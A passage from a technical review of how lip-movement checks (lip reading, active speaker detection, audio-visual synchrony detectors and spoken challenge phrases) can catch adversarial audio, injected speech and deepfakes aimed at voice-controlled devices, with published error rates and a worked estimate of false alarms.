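The cloned voices in *FakeAVCeleb* (2021), however, repeat the original speaker's words. A recogniser transcribed each genuine video, and a voice cloner read that text aloud in the same person's voice. The cloned audio is out of sync with the lips but has the same words, apart from transcription errors, so a transcript test should find little wrong with it. Li and colleagues also scored the clips by comparing AV-HuBERT's features for sound and lips frame by frame, which is sensitive to timing, and reached an AUC of 0.992. These clips are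 a poor test of attacks that make a device obey a different command, because such attacks can't keep the original words.

DiMoDif probably failed because of its training data. Koutlis and Papadopoulos obtained the AUC of 0.516 on cloned-voice clips by training it on the other types of forgery in FakeAVCeleb, all of which have an altered face. It probably learned signs of a forged mouth, which are absent when only the sound is fake. When trained on AV-Deepfake1M, which includes clips with only the sound altered, it had an AUC of 0.955 on the same cloned-voice clips. Deshmukh, Hambarde and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that detectors that classify which stream is fake may judge whether each stream is authentic without checking that the two agree in meaning. A detector for adversarial audio or injected speech would need training examples in which the video is real.

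FakeAVCeleb also has a flaw that can inflate the scores of trained detectors. According to *DeepFake Doctor* (2025), its clips with fake audio begin with a short silence that the genuine clips lack. DiMoDif doesn't seem to have relied on this silence, since it would have let DiMoDif detect the cloned-voice clips too.

### How accurate is lip reading?

The more accurate the lip reader is, the lower the threshold can be. The table gives word error rates from video alone. Ranges come from the three models in *AVSRBench*: AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR (by Ma, Petridis and Pantic) and Llama-AVSR, which uses a large language model to write the text.

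| Material | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 19–29% | Jain and Harte, *AVSRBench* |
| Volunteers reading sentences, facing the camera | 46–88% | same |
| GRID commands, no training on GRID | 67–116% | same |
| Conversation on Zoom | 93–311% | same |

Other recent figures for TED talks are similar. *Phoneme-Level Visual Speech Recognition via Point-Visual Fusion and Language Model Reconstruction* (2025) reports 20.3 per cent and cites another system that reached 17.0 per cent after training on 90,000 hours of data.

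These models trained on speech similar to TED talks, and they have more trouble with commands. Given silent video of "place blue in b 7 please", AV-HuBERT produced "but it's blue and pizzaval bees". Short clips are even harder, and many voice commands last about two seconds. On Zoom recordings, Auto-AVSR's error rate was 105 per cent for clips of two seconds or more and 127 per cent for shorter ones.

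Lip reading is much more accurate when the model has been trained on the same kind of sentences it is tested on. *NAVIR* (2026) summarises earlier results on GRID, where the lowest recent error rate is 1.8 per cent for a model trained on that dataset, and 10.2 per cent when the speakers are new to the model. GRID allows only 64,000 sentences, all built the same way, so a model that has learned the pattern has few words to choose from at each position.

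Lip-reading models depend heavily on knowledge of language. In *The Lipreading Gap*, Jain and Harte (2026) tested them on 2,189 isolated words, with no sentence to help. The best model got 65 per cent wrong and people got 83 per cent wrong. The models' errors correlated more closely with how rare a word was in the training data than with how hard it was to see. A program with no video, given only the first three phonemes of each word, identified 41 per cent of the words correctly, compared with 35 per cent for the best lip-reading model.

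Lip readers built on large language models are a risky choice for this check because they can make up text. One of them transcribed a person saying "gondola" as "you are not alone". On Zoom, Llama-AVSR turned short replies such as "yeah" into long unrelated passages, which raised its error rate to 311 per cent. A check that used it would therefore flag many genuine commands.

### Words that look alike

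Better models won't remove every error. Suppose a GRID speaker says "place blue at b four now" and an attack changes the transcript to "place blue at p four now". The lip movements fit both sentences, as with "pay Pat" and "pay Matt". A robot arm following the command would put the piece on the wrong square.

Even if the lip reader happens to output b, the distance is only 2 edits in 48 characters, or 0.04. One misread word in a genuine command can easily cause a larger distance, so any usable threshold would accept the attack.

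Low average error rates can hide this blind spot. Each six-word sentence in GRID includes one of 25 letters. If all letters were equally common, a lip reader that guessed at random between b and p but read everything else perfectly would have a word error rate of 2/25 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 0.7 per cent, which is better than the best published result.

A defender could convert both texts to visemes before comparing them. "Play" and "may" would then differ only by the l. The conversion also removes harmless spelling differences, such as "b 7" and "be 7", which the letter-by-letter distance counts as edits. *The Lipreading Gap* reports that the model that got 65 per cent of isolated words wrong had a viseme score of 0.82, meaning that most of the mouth shapes in its answers were right. This gives some reason to expect fewer false alarms from comparing visemes. The comparison cannot detect a swap of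 b and p, but the letter-based test would rarely catch one anyway.

### Checking for closed lips

Agarwal and colleagues check only whether the lips close on p, b and m, without lip reading. They transcribe the sound, correct the transcript by hand, and use alignment software to find when each phoneme occurs. For every p, b or m, they inspect six video frames around its start and count the sound as correct if the lips are fully closed in at least one. A person can judge the frames, or a program can measure brightness along a vertical line through the mouth, where visible teeth and the dark gap behind them show that the mouth is open.

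The lips closed on almost all of these sounds in genuine videos, but on 19 to 91 per cent of them across four sets of fakes. A few errors are enough to expose a long video as fake. Manual inspection of 30-second clips caught nearly all the fakes in three of the sets and misclassified about 4 per cent of the genuine videos.

Commands are much shorter. The genuine videos had 0.71 of these sounds per second, or about 1.4 in two seconds. If the sounds occurred at random, a quarter of two-second commands would contain none. The command "Open the front door" has one, the p.

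The test would also need changes before it could detect adversarial audio. Correcting the transcript by hand would restore what the woman said and erase the evidence of the attack. A defender would have to keep the false text and find when the recogniser placed the p of "open". The frame-by-frame output of a CTC recogniser gives this timing at least roughly. If the woman's lips are apart at that moment, the transcript is suspect.

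Datta, Ranga and colleagues (2025), in *PIA*, argue that fixed rules about phonemes and lip shapes miss modern deepfakes because newer software draws mouths too well. Their detector learns from 14 phonemes, the shape of the lips and changes in facial identity, and reaches an AUC of 0.98 on DeepSpeak v2.0, a recent collection. Their objection applies less to adversarial audio with untouched video, because no software has redrawn the speaker's mouth to fit the false words.

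### Moving the test to adversarial audio

A defender has to compare the lip movements with the exact text that the device is about to act on. Any good recogniser can supply the text for detecting deepfakes, because the false words are in the sound. But adversarial audio may fool only the recogniser it was made for. A second recogniser might correctly output "play some music", which matches the lips, so the check would pass while the attacked recogniser's output made the device open the door. DiMoDif has the same weakness if its features come from a different recogniser, since those features may reflect what a listener hears. It might detect the disturbance with features from the attacked recogniser, but Koutlis and Papadopoulos tested it with ordinary distortions of the sound, not adversarial ones.

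With the right transcript, lip reading checks the text that the attack produces, whereas a synchrony score depends on the noise disturbing a second network. An attacker who wants a different command has to change that text, so making the noise fainter doesn't help them evade the check.

Suppose a lip reader misreads each word of a six-word GRID command with a probability of 10 per cent, about the published rate for new speakers, and the check flags any command in which at least three words disagree with the transcript. If errors are independent and the recogniser transcribes genuine speech perfectly, the check flags about 1.6 per cent of genuine commands. An attacker who picks a target sentence at random changes three or more words about 99 per cent of the time, so the check would catch nearly all such attacks. By a rough conversion, the synchrony score caught at best 57 per cent of attacks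 with chosen words, and it raised more false alarms.

This estimate is optimistic. Real lip-reading errors cluster in clips with unclear speakers or poor video, which would raise the false alarm rate. Ma and colleagues' attacks also altered the pixels, which might make the lip reading less accurate. An attacker can also choose a target close to what the speaker said, such as changing only "four" to "nine" in a six-word sentence. The check would miss this attack unless the lip reader also made two mistakes.

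Lip reading is much less promising as a check for a device that accepts any sentence. With lip-reading errors of 67 per cent or more on unfamiliar commands, the lip reader's output would often differ from a correct transcript in most words, and no threshold would separate genuine speech from an attack. A defender could make the task easier by using the lip reader to score the transcript against the video. Auto-AVSR is partly a CTC model, so it can compute how probable a given sentence is from the lips alone. If the transcript is "open the front door", the device could compare that sentence's probability with that of the lip reader's best guess, and ask for confirmation if the gap is large. Choosing between two candidate sentences is easier than finding the right one among all possible sentences, though nobody seems to have tried this against adversarial audio.

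## Can lip checks catch speech that the visible person did not say?

Injected speech should be easier to catch than adversarial audio because the voice isn't the visible person's. The task is easier when that person's mouth is still, because the check only has to detect that someone is speaking and that the visible person isn't. If the visible person is also talking, the check has to detect that the voice doesn't match the lip movements, and several models only appear to do this.

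The evidence comes from research on finding the speaker in a video, detecting tampered video and preventing fraudulent logins. None of the experiments tested whether a voice-controlled device would act on a false command.

### A voice and a still mouth

The simplest test measures how far apart the lips are. *VocalEyes* (2026), which describes an augmented-reality system that shows captions next to whoever is speaking, uses the *mouth aspect ratio*:

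MAR = (d_left + d_centre + d_right) / (3 × mouth width)

The three distances are gaps between the upper and lower lip. If the gaps are 6, 9 and 6 pixels and the mouth is 50 pixels wide, the ratio is 21/150, or 0.14. A single ratio is weak evidence of whether someone is speaking, since a listener with an open mouth has a high ratio and a speaker saying "m" has a ratio near zero. The captioning system therefore tracks the ratio over ten frames and measures how much it changes from one frame to the next, how much it varies over the whole window, and its largest change within five frames.

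A defender could combine a lip check with a voice activity detector, a program that detects whether audio contains speech. If the microphone picks up "open the front door" while the visible person's lips stay still, the words came from somewhere else. Improving the audio doesn't help an attacker get past this check. But people also move their lips when they chew, laugh or talk to someone else, and a command that arrives at such a moment would pass the check.

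The test also depends on finding the lips. *LASER* (Nguyen, Yu and Lee, 2025) reports that a standard program for locating points on the face found no lip points in about 15 per cent of the face sequences from one set of films and 39 per cent of those from a set of recent online videos.

### Active speaker detection

Models trained for this job are called active speaker detectors. *AVA-ActiveSpeaker* (2019), which introduced a widely used dataset of film clips, defines the task as deciding whether a given face is speaking at a given time. In a typical detector, one network processes the images of the face and another processes the sound. The detector combines their outputs, uses context from before and after each moment, and gives the probability that the person is speaking in each video frame. TalkNet, which Chen and colleagues attacked with noise, is one such detector.

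The usual measure is mean average precision. The detector ranks all the faces by how likely they are to be speaking, and the score approaches 100 if the real speakers come first. The best detectors score above 95 on the film clips. *Revisiting Active Speaker Detection* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniTalk, a harder collection built from 44.5 hours of online video. The best detector scored 83.2 on UniTalk, and 77.9 on scenes that combined difficulties such as background noise and several visible faces. A version trained only on the film clips scored 64.8 on the same scenes.

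UniTalk's labelling rules suit a defender. They count a person as not speaking if the person mouths words silently, or is silent on screen while a narrator talks off screen. The second case is the same as a loudspeaker playing commands in front of someone who says nothing.

Google has put an active speaker detector into the Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera. *Look and Talk* (Nguyen and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes the feature that uses it, which lets people give commands without first saying "Hey Google". The device recognises an enrolled user's face within about 1.5 metres and estimates whether they are looking at the screen. It uses five video frames and half a second of sound to check whether that person is the one speaking. It also compares the voice with the enrolled user's and checks whether the words sound like a request.

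This shows that a home device can check for a moving mouth quickly enough for ordinary use. However, Google designed the feature for convenience, as a second way to start a request. The wake word still works, so a loudspeaker could presumably play "Hey Google" and bypass the camera. Google also lists the feature as unavailable while the display is playing music or video.

### When the visible person is talking too

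An active speaker detector can score well without comparing the voice with the lip movements, so a good score does not show that it would notice a voice belonging to someone else. In *Rethinking Audio-visual Synchronization for Active Speaker Detection*, Wuerkaixi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained one model to decide from the sound alone whether anyone was speaking, and another to decide from the picture alone whether the lips were moving. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gave a score of 90.7 on the film clips, against 92.3 for TalkNet.

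They then replaced the speech in half of the test videos with speech from other videos and counted the people in those videos as not speaking. TalkNet's score fell to 53.9. A detector that found every combination of a voice and moving lips, but couldn't tell whether the two matched, would score only slightly lower, at about 50, because about half of the faces it ranked highest would be counted as not speaking.

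The training data partly explains this. Some of the clips come from dubbed films, and their labels count an actor as speaking even when the voice is someone else's. A model trained on them learns to accept mismatched voices. *LASER* reports similar results for LoCoNet, a newer detector. When the sound came from a different video, every frame should have been labelled "not speaking", but LoCoNet got only 57 to 76 per cent of frames right on three datasets. These figures probably overstate its ability to detect mismatches, because some of the frames show people whose mouths were closed. Training with lip positions raised the figures by 2 to 3 percentage points.

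Wuerkaixi and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the training examples. They swapped the sound between clips of people speaking, labelled the results "not speaking", and gave the model information about the order of the frames. The score rose from 53.9 to 79.3 on the half-swapped film clips, and from 55.3 to 87.4 on a similar test with YouTube debates and talk shows. SyncNet, the synchrony network that Ma and colleagues used, scored 87.2 on the second test.

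An ordinary active speaker detector is therefore good at detecting a still mouth but poor at detecting replaced speech. If the woman in the earlier example is chatting to a friend when a loudspeaker plays "open the front door", the detector will probably attribute the command to her.

### Using a speech recogniser's features

A detector needs training on examples of replaced speech to catch it. In *Tampered Speaker Inconsistency Detection with Phonetically Aware Audio-visual Features*, Korshunov, Halstead and colleagues (2019) made such examples by replacing the audio in videos of one person with audio of another. Where possible, they chose a recording of the same or a similar phrase, which makes the swap harder to detect than one that changes the command.

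Their detector represents the mouth as 42 distances between 20 points on the lips. For the sound, they compared features based on MFCCs, the frequency summaries that SyncNet also uses, with features taken from inside a speech recognition network trained to identify 5,302 fragments of phonemes. The detector groups the features into 0.2-second blocks, compresses them, and passes them to a network that processes the blocks in order and classifies the video as genuine or not.

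| Material | Equal error rate with MFCCs | Equal error rate with recogniser features |
|---|---|---|
| GRID: six-word commands, recorded in a studio | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| VidTIMIT: short set phrases | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| AMI: office meetings | 34.7% | 27.4% |

The recogniser's features helped on all three. MFCCs also vary with the speaker's voice and the microphone, neither of which affects the lips. A recogniser learns to ignore much of this variation and keep what distinguishes one speech sound from another. The figures are for whichever of several network sizes did best on the test clips, so they are somewhat optimistic. On VidTIMIT, the error rate with recogniser features ranged from 17.4 to 24.7 per cent across network sizes.

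An equal error rate of 27.4 per cent would make the detector useless in an office. The AMI clips averaged 22 seconds and the GRID clips lasted 3 seconds, so a lack of speech can't explain the difference. Korshunov and colleagues point to faces in profile, interruptions, and genuine clips that show one person while someone behind the camera is talking.

More training data helped only when it resembled the test data. Training a detector on GRID's 27 hours of video cut the error rate on VidTIMIT, which has less than an hour, to 9.8 per cent. On AMI's meeting recordings, the best GRID-trained detector had an error rate of 31.3 per cent, higher than that of a detector trained on AMI itself.

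### SyncSpeech

When soundtracks are swapped between people, a detector may learn to spot voices that don't suit the face rather than words that don't match the lips. Zong and colleagues designed the SyncSpeech benchmark to separate these two kinds of mismatch. They started from LRS3, a collection of clips from TED talks, and gave each speaker new words, taken from another person or from a different recording of the same person. Where the lengths differed, they sped up or slowed down the new speech by up to 20 per cent.

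The scenarios also differ in whether and how the mouth is altered. Scenario 0 uses genuine videos. Scenarios 1 and 2 replace only the sound, with another person's voice in 1 and the same person's voice in 2. Scenarios 3 and 4 use the same two kinds of voice but also regenerate the mouth with a program called Wav2Lip. Scenarios 5 and 6 do the same with Video-Retalking, which was not used to make the detector's training data.

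The training set has 20,000 genuine and 20,000 forged videos. The main test has 320 genuine videos and 320 for each of scenarios 1 to 4, half of them with speakers who also appear in the training set. A separate test uses 627 videos for the second retalking program. The detector uses two seconds of each video, about the length of a short voice command.

Zong and colleagues call their detector C-MIND. One network turns each moment of sound into a list of numbers **a**, another turns the matching picture of the mouth into a list **v** of the same length, and the detector combines them for every moment t:

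c_t = [ a_t ; v_t ; a_t × v_t ; |a_t − v_t| ]

The semicolons mean that the lists are placed end to end, and the multiplication and subtraction work on one pair of numbers at a time. If **a** is (0.9, −0.4) and **v** is (0.8, 0.5), the products are 0.72 and −0.20, and the differences are 0.1 and 0.9. Only the first pair agrees, and the later layers receive this comparison without having to work it out. The detector summarises the combined lists over the two seconds and outputs a probability that the video is forged. It uses no transcript or earlier recording of the person.

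The table shows the share of videos classified correctly by C-MIND, by SyncNet as Zong and colleagues reproduced it, and by ten human volunteers.

| Videos | C-MIND | SyncNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 99.1% | 25.6% | 91.6% |
| Sound replaced, mouth untouched | 95.8% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Sound replaced, mouth regenerated by Wav2Lip | 94.2% | 79.7% | 36.1% |
| Sound replaced, mouth regenerated by Video-Retalking | 82.8% | 80.2% | not tested |

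C-MIND flagged 3 of the 320 genuine videos and missed 27 of the 640 in which only the sound had been replaced. With so few false alarms, the true false-alarm rate for videos like these could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.7 per cent. C-MIND did far better than the synchrony score in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but the attacks in that experiment left the speaker's own voice in place and were probably harder to detect.

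C-MIND caught 95.6 per cent of replacements with someone else's voice and 95.9 per cent with the speaker's own, so it must rely mainly on how well the sound matches the lip movements. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing by using an old recording of the victim, or presumably a good clone of their voice. Among videos with only the sound replaced, C-MIND caught 98.4 per cent when the speaker appeared in the training set and 93.1 per cent when they didn't.

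### Why SyncNet did so badly

SyncNet flagged 79.1 per cent of the videos with replaced sound but also 74.4 per cent of the genuine ones, so it did little better than flagging videos at random. This result is hard to reconcile with its score of 87.2 on YouTube debates and talk shows, unless its performance depends heavily on the kind of recording.

Aides, Dov and Aronowitz give good evidence in *Robust Audiovisual Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication* that lip checks can catch speech that the visible person did not say. They used recordings from a phone and a tablet, held at arm's length, of people saying a pass-phrase lasting about 1.5 seconds. They made forgeries by combining the sound with a different video of the same speaker. The original network, trained on BBC broadcasts, had an equal error rate of 31.9 per cent. The same design trained on recordings from the two devices,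 with different people in the training and test sets, had an error rate of 1.85 per cent.

The retrained network handled the short clips, so their length can't be the main problem. The network needed training on similar recordings. C-MIND had such training for SyncSpeech and SyncNet seemingly did not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of C-MIND's lead comes from its design. A defender with a few thousand recordings from their own device might do well with either.

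### Comparing moment by moment

Zong and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their detector, and these tests show more clearly what the design contributes. The AUC covers all scenarios except Video-Retalking.

| Version | Genuine videos accepted | Replaced sound caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises sound and mouth separately, then compares | 93.1% | 6.3% | 0.741 |
| Joins sound and mouth at every moment | 99.4% | 92.7% | 0.989 |
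| Adds products and differences | 98.1% | 92.8% | 0.987 |
| Also starts from pretrained networks | 99.1% | 95.8% | 0.994 |
| Uses the whole face, with products and differences | 45.9% | 59.1% | 0.530 |

The version in the top row averages each two-second track before comparing the two, and it misses nearly all the videos with replaced sound. Both tracks in such a video are genuine, so neither average looks unusual. Detecting the mismatch requires knowing which sound goes with which mouth movement, and averaging discards that information. For example, shuffling the mouth frames would not change their average. This version still caught about 83 per cent of the Wav2Lip videos, probably because a synthetic mouth leaves traces in the picture that remain after averaging.

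Zong and colleagues changed the speed of some of the replacement speech, so a detector might have learned to recognise that processing instead of the mismatch with the lips. The version that summarises sound separately caught only 6 per cent of the forgeries, which helps to rule this out. It should have caught far more if the sound alone had been enough to identify them.

Products and differences added almost nothing for replaced sound. Starting from networks already trained to recognise people by their voice and lip movements helped more. The whole-face result is strange because the face includes the mouth. Zong and colleagues think that expression and head position obscure the lip movements, but an AUC so close to chance could also mean that the training failed.

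### Limits of the SyncSpeech results

Zong and colleagues regard retalking programs that the detector hasn't encountered as its clearest weakness. C-MIND caught 519 of the 627 Video-Retalking forgeries (83 per cent), compared with about 94 per cent of those made with Wav2Lip, probably because different programs leave different faults in the image of the mouth. The human volunteers accepted nearly two-thirds of the Wav2Lip videos as genuine, so a device can't rely on people reviewing suspicious clips to correct its mistakes.

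C-MIND also classified 278 of 280 FakeAVCeleb videos correctly after training on other videos from the same collection. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that this adds little evidence about how it would handle new forgeries. They did not test the detector with compressed video, lower resolution or background noise, or compare it with the strongest recent detectors. They also accept that the benchmark may still contain unintended clues.

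For a voice-controlled device, the lack of tests with background noise matters most. Zong and colleagues replaced the whole soundtrack, as an attacker with access to the digital recording could. A loudspeaker in the room would instead add speech and echoes to whatever the visible person is saying. Part of the sound would then match the lips, and nobody seems to have measured how well C-MIND would detect the part that doesn't.

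### Asking for a fresh phrase

Comparing sound with lip movements cannot catch a replay of a genuine recording. If an attacker films the owner saying "open the front door" and later feeds the whole clip to the device, the words, sound and lip movements match because they come from the same real event.

In *challenge and response*, the system picks a random phrase, asks the person to say it, and accepts only a recording that contains it. An old video won't have the right words unless the attacker happens to have filmed the person saying them. *Spoofing Detection via Simultaneous Verification of Audio-Visual Synchronicity and Transcription* (Schönherr, Zeiler and Kolossa, 2017) proposes checking both the words and the synchrony between audio and lip movement, because an attacker who has to pass only one test can forge the part it examines.

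Suppose that the system asks for "seven green lamps".

| Attempt | Are the words right? | Do sound and lips match? |
|---|---|---|
| Old video of the owner with its original sound | no | yes |
| Cloned voice saying the phrase, with a photograph | yes | no |
| Cloned voice saying the phrase, with an old video | yes | no |
| Cloned voice saying the phrase, with the mouth regenerated to fit | yes | yes, if the forgery is good |

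Schönherr and colleagues used coupled hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of states, such as the successive sounds of a word, each of which makes certain observations likely. The coupled version has one chain for the sound and one for the lips. The chains can be slightly out of sync, as sound and lips are in real speech, but the state of each affects the next state of the other. Because the system chose the phrase, the expected states are known in advance. The system can measure how well the recording fits them and how closely the two chains stay in sync. Using both kinds of evidence made detection more robust than their baseline, and it also worked for speakers who were new to the models.

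Knowing the phrase also makes the lip reading much easier, because the system only has to decide whether the lip movements fit "seven green lamps". A good prompt would use mouth shapes that differ clearly.

The protection also depends on how many phrases there are. If the system chooses from 20 phrases and the attacker has filmed the owner saying 5 of them, a quarter of the attempts will succeed. Six random digits allow a million combinations. But a system that recognises people by how their lips move may need recordings of each person saying each phrase. The system in *Enhancing the Security of Visual Speaker Authentication Based on Dynamic Lip-Print Analysis* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this need by learning how a person forms individual visemes, so it can add new prompts without more recordings.

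Uzun, Chung and colleagues (2018) warned that logins which ask users to blink or smile are at risk from software that models a person's face and voice, and found many commercial recognition services vulnerable to even primitive attacks. Asking for a spoken phrase is a stronger check, because a forger must produce the right sounds and the right mouth movements at the same time. But retalking software produces both. *Learning Forgery-Aware Lip Representations Without Forgery Priors* describes it as a severe threat to systems that verify people by their lip movements during prompted speech, and notes that defences trained on known forgeries do poorly on new ones. A fresh phrase gives the attacker only a few seconds to create the forgery, but doesn't make it impossible.

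### Fixed pass-phrases

A system can also ask for the same phrase every time and compare each attempt with an earlier recording. Aides and Aronowitz did this with phrases such as "my voice is my password" in *Text-Dependent Audiovisual Synchrony Detection for Spoofing Detection in Mobile Person Recognition* (2016). Their method never compares sound with lip movement directly, so it avoids the problem that the delay between them varies between speech sounds.

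Nobody says a phrase at exactly the same speed twice. *Dynamic time warping* is a procedure that stretches and squeezes one recording until it fits another as closely as possible. Aides and Aronowitz use it to match the new sound to the old sound, and separately to match the new mouth images to the old ones. If the speaker drew out the word "voice" today, both matches should show the same stretch. The score is

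S = (mismatch of the mouth images when stretched like the sound) − (mismatch of the mouth images at their own best stretch)

With invented numbers, a genuine attempt might score 42 − 40 = 2. If an attacker combined the right sound with another video, stretching the mouth images in the same way as the sound would give a poor match, and the score might be 90 − 55 = 35.

Aides and Aronowitz recorded 41 people on a phone and a tablet and tested two attacks. Both used real audio of the victim saying the right phrase. The photo attack paired it with a picture of the victim, held in front of a camera and moved slightly, and the video attack paired it with real video of the victim saying a different phrase.

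| Attack | Equal error rate with one earlier recording | With three earlier recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1.55% | 0.75% |
| Video | 4.6% | 2.7% |

These are low error rates for clips of 1.5 seconds, but they depend on mouth features that Aides and Aronowitz trained for this task. With a standard description of image shapes, the error rate for the video attack was 15 per cent even with three earlier recordings. The later study with Dov combined the same idea with SyncNet's networks. With the original BBC-trained networks and three earlier recordings, the error rate was 1.9 per cent, compared with 31.9 per cent for SyncNet's plain distance. Earlier recordings of the same person can therefore make up for a network that was not trained on video from the device's own camera.

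But a fixed phrase gives no protection against a full replay, because anyone who films the owner logging in has both the right sound and the matching lip movements. Aides and Aronowitz acknowledge that fixed phrases are open to playback, but they chose one partly because prompted phrases can make the system up to five times as likely to misjudge whose voice it is.

A wake word such as "Hey Google" is also a fixed phrase, so a device could check it this way without asking the user to do anything extra. The check would cover only the wake word, so an attacker could let the owner say it and then replace the command that follows.

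### The cost for voice commands

People may accept having to read out a phrase to log in to a bank, but probably not to hear a song. The phrase takes a second or two to say, and the device first has to display it or read it aloud, so a two-second request might take six seconds or more. Nguyen and Chaudhuri treated an added delay of hundreds of milliseconds as a significant problem, and they intended their feature to spare people from saying even the wake word.

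A device could save the challenge for actions that are hard to undo, such as unlocking a door or sending money. The wording of the prompt matters because repeating a random phrase shows that a live person spoke, but not that they asked for the action. If adversarial noise turns "play some music" into "open the front door" and the device responds with "please say seven green lamps", the user may well say it, assuming it has something to do with the music. If the device instead says "to open the front door, say seven green lamps", the user learns that the device got the request wrong and can refuse.

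## How often is genuine speech rejected, and what do poor light and turned faces do?

Almost all commands are genuine, so a check that rarely rejects a genuine command can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. A device that asks "did you mean to open the front door?" after every alarm would then mostly be asking people who did mean it. Dim rooms, turned heads and bad connections add to the false alarms, because a mouth the camera sees poorly looks like one that doesn't match the sound.

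### One million commands

Suppose a voice service receives a million commands, 100 of which are attacks. Suppose also that its check catches 96 per cent of attacks and flags 0.94 per cent of genuine commands, roughly C-MIND's rates on SyncSpeech videos with replaced sound.

attacks caught = 100 × 0.96 = 96

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.0094 ≈ 9,400

share of alarms that are real = 96 / (96 + 9,400) ≈ 1%

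In general, if p is the share of commands that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = pD / ( pD + (1 − p)F )

A better detection rate would hardly change this result, since even perfect detection would only raise the 96 to 100. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. A tester would need about 30,000 genuine clips without a single false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that a check is this good. C-MIND's rate comes from 320 genuine videos, and its margin of error ranges from about 3,000 to 27,000 false alarms in a million commands.

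In a household that gives 20 commands a day, the check would raise a false alarm about every five days, and an attack would occur about every 500 days. Before the first attack, the family would have answered "yes" to more than 90 questions prompted by false alarms, and they may well answer "yes" when the attack prompts the same question.

A stricter threshold for raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The table shows this trade-off for the same imaginary check at different thresholds, assuming that the scores of genuine and attacked clips follow bell curves of equal width.

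| False alarm rate | False alarms | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 0.94% | 9,400 | 96 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 84 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 65 | 39% |

The figures in the lower rows are probably too optimistic, because real scores often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. A few genuine clips with very poor video would be enough to make those figures wrong.

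The synchrony score does much worse by the same calculation. Its best AUC for attacks with chosen words was 0.90, at which it would catch about 3 of the 100 attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. Ma and colleagues used a far looser threshold and reached an F1 of at most 0.82 against attacks that forced a whole sentence. If their test had equal numbers of attacked and genuine clips and the detector misjudged both equally often, it flagged 18 per cent of the genuine ones, which would mean 180,000 false alarms in a million commands.

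A device can raise the share of alarms that are real by checking only risky commands. Suppose 2 per cent of commands unlock something or spend money, and all 100 attacks are among these 20,000. The check catches 96 attacks and raises about 190 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms are real. It also never interrupts other requests, such as playing a song.

### False alarms in published tests

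Few studies of lip checks report a false alarm rate directly. *Lips Are Lying* (Liu, She and colleagues, 2024) reports false positive rates of 4, 6 and 8 per cent on three collections of videos for LipFD, which detects videos whose lip movements have been altered to match new audio. LipFD compares the mouth, face and head with the frequencies in the sound. At those rates, a million genuine commands would produce 40,000 to 80,000 false alarms.

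Another of their results makes it unclear which error these rates describe. The false positive rate rose to 34 per cent when the fakes came from a retalking program called TalkLip. A false alarm rate depends only on genuine clips, so changing the forgery software shouldn't affect it. Perhaps Liu and colleagues counted genuine videos as the "positives", which would make their false negative rates the false alarm rates. Those are 4 to 5 per cent on the three collections, so the conclusion for a voice device is much the same.

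Koutlis and Papadopoulos tried DiMoDif, their frame-by-frame detector, on 204 internet videos, of which 75 were genuine. Their software first cut the videos into pieces and discarded any that lasted less than two seconds or in which the face was small or missing. DiMoDif still flagged some of the remaining footage in 72 of the 75 genuine videos. The median share flagged was 9 per cent, and the highest was 61 per cent. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more fakes, and DiMoDif already flagged nothing in at least 13 of the fakes.

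Most of these videos are much longer than a voice command, which gives a detector more chances to make an error. But the software would have discarded a command of under two seconds before it reached the detector.

Some false alarms are unrelated to picture quality. In one genuine clip, DiMoDif flagged one second in which the speaker was imitating someone panting. Panting makes sound and moves the mouth, but it contains no words for a speech recogniser and a lip reader to detect. Laughing or coughing during a command might cause the same error.

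Comparing features frame by frame avoids some false alarms that comparing transcripts would raise. DiMoDif, which uses a score of 1 to mean certainly fake, averaged 0.19 on one dataset and 0.16 on another for genuine videos whose two transcripts were almost completely different (a distance above 0.8).

### How a bad picture becomes a false alarm

A lip check processes the video in several steps, and a fault at any of them can end in a false alarm.

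First, a program has to find the face and the points that mark the lips. It may fail if the face is small, poorly lit, covered or seen from the side, as it often did in the *LASER* study. A complete failure at this step is relatively harmless, because the device can detect that it has no mouth to check.

Next, the program cuts out the mouth and scales it to a fixed size. The lip reader in *Head-Pose-Aware Visual Speech Recognition with FiLM Modulation* (Teng, Zhang and Saitoh, 2026), for example, takes squares of 96 by 96 pixels. If someone stands across the room and their mouth is 20 pixels wide, enlarging the picture adds no detail. The cut-out also shifts when the lip points jump between frames, so a still mouth appears to move.

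The frame rate limits which movements the video records. If the lips close for 80 milliseconds to make a "p", a camera running at 25 frames a second will show them closed in at least one frame, because its frames are 40 milliseconds apart. A camera that slows to 10 frames a second in a dark room takes a picture every 100 milliseconds and can miss the closure. The recording then has the sound of a "p" with an open mouth, a mismatch that a check for closed lips treats as a sign of forgery.

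The encoder then turns the image into a list of numbers, even when the mouth is unclear. SyncNet has no output that means "can't tell". The list for an unclear mouth is far from the list for the sound at every time shift, so the confidence score falls, as it does under attack. In a transcript check, the lip-reading model predicts words even where the mouth isn't visible, so its transcript differs more from the one produced from the audio.

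A small share of commands with a bad view of the speaker's lips can cause most of the false alarms. Suppose the check flags 0.94 per cent of genuine commands with a clear view and 20 per cent of those with a bad one, and that one command in ten has a bad view (the 20 per cent and the one in ten are invented). In a million genuine commands, the clear views would produce about 8,500 false alarms and the bad ones 20,000.

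### Blur, grain and compression

The most detailed measurements of a lip-based detector on degraded video come from DiMoDif, though they concern forged video rather than adversarial audio. Koutlis and Papadopoulos applied seven kinds of picture distortion, each at five strengths, to test videos from FakeAVCeleb. DiMoDif was not trained on any of these distortions.

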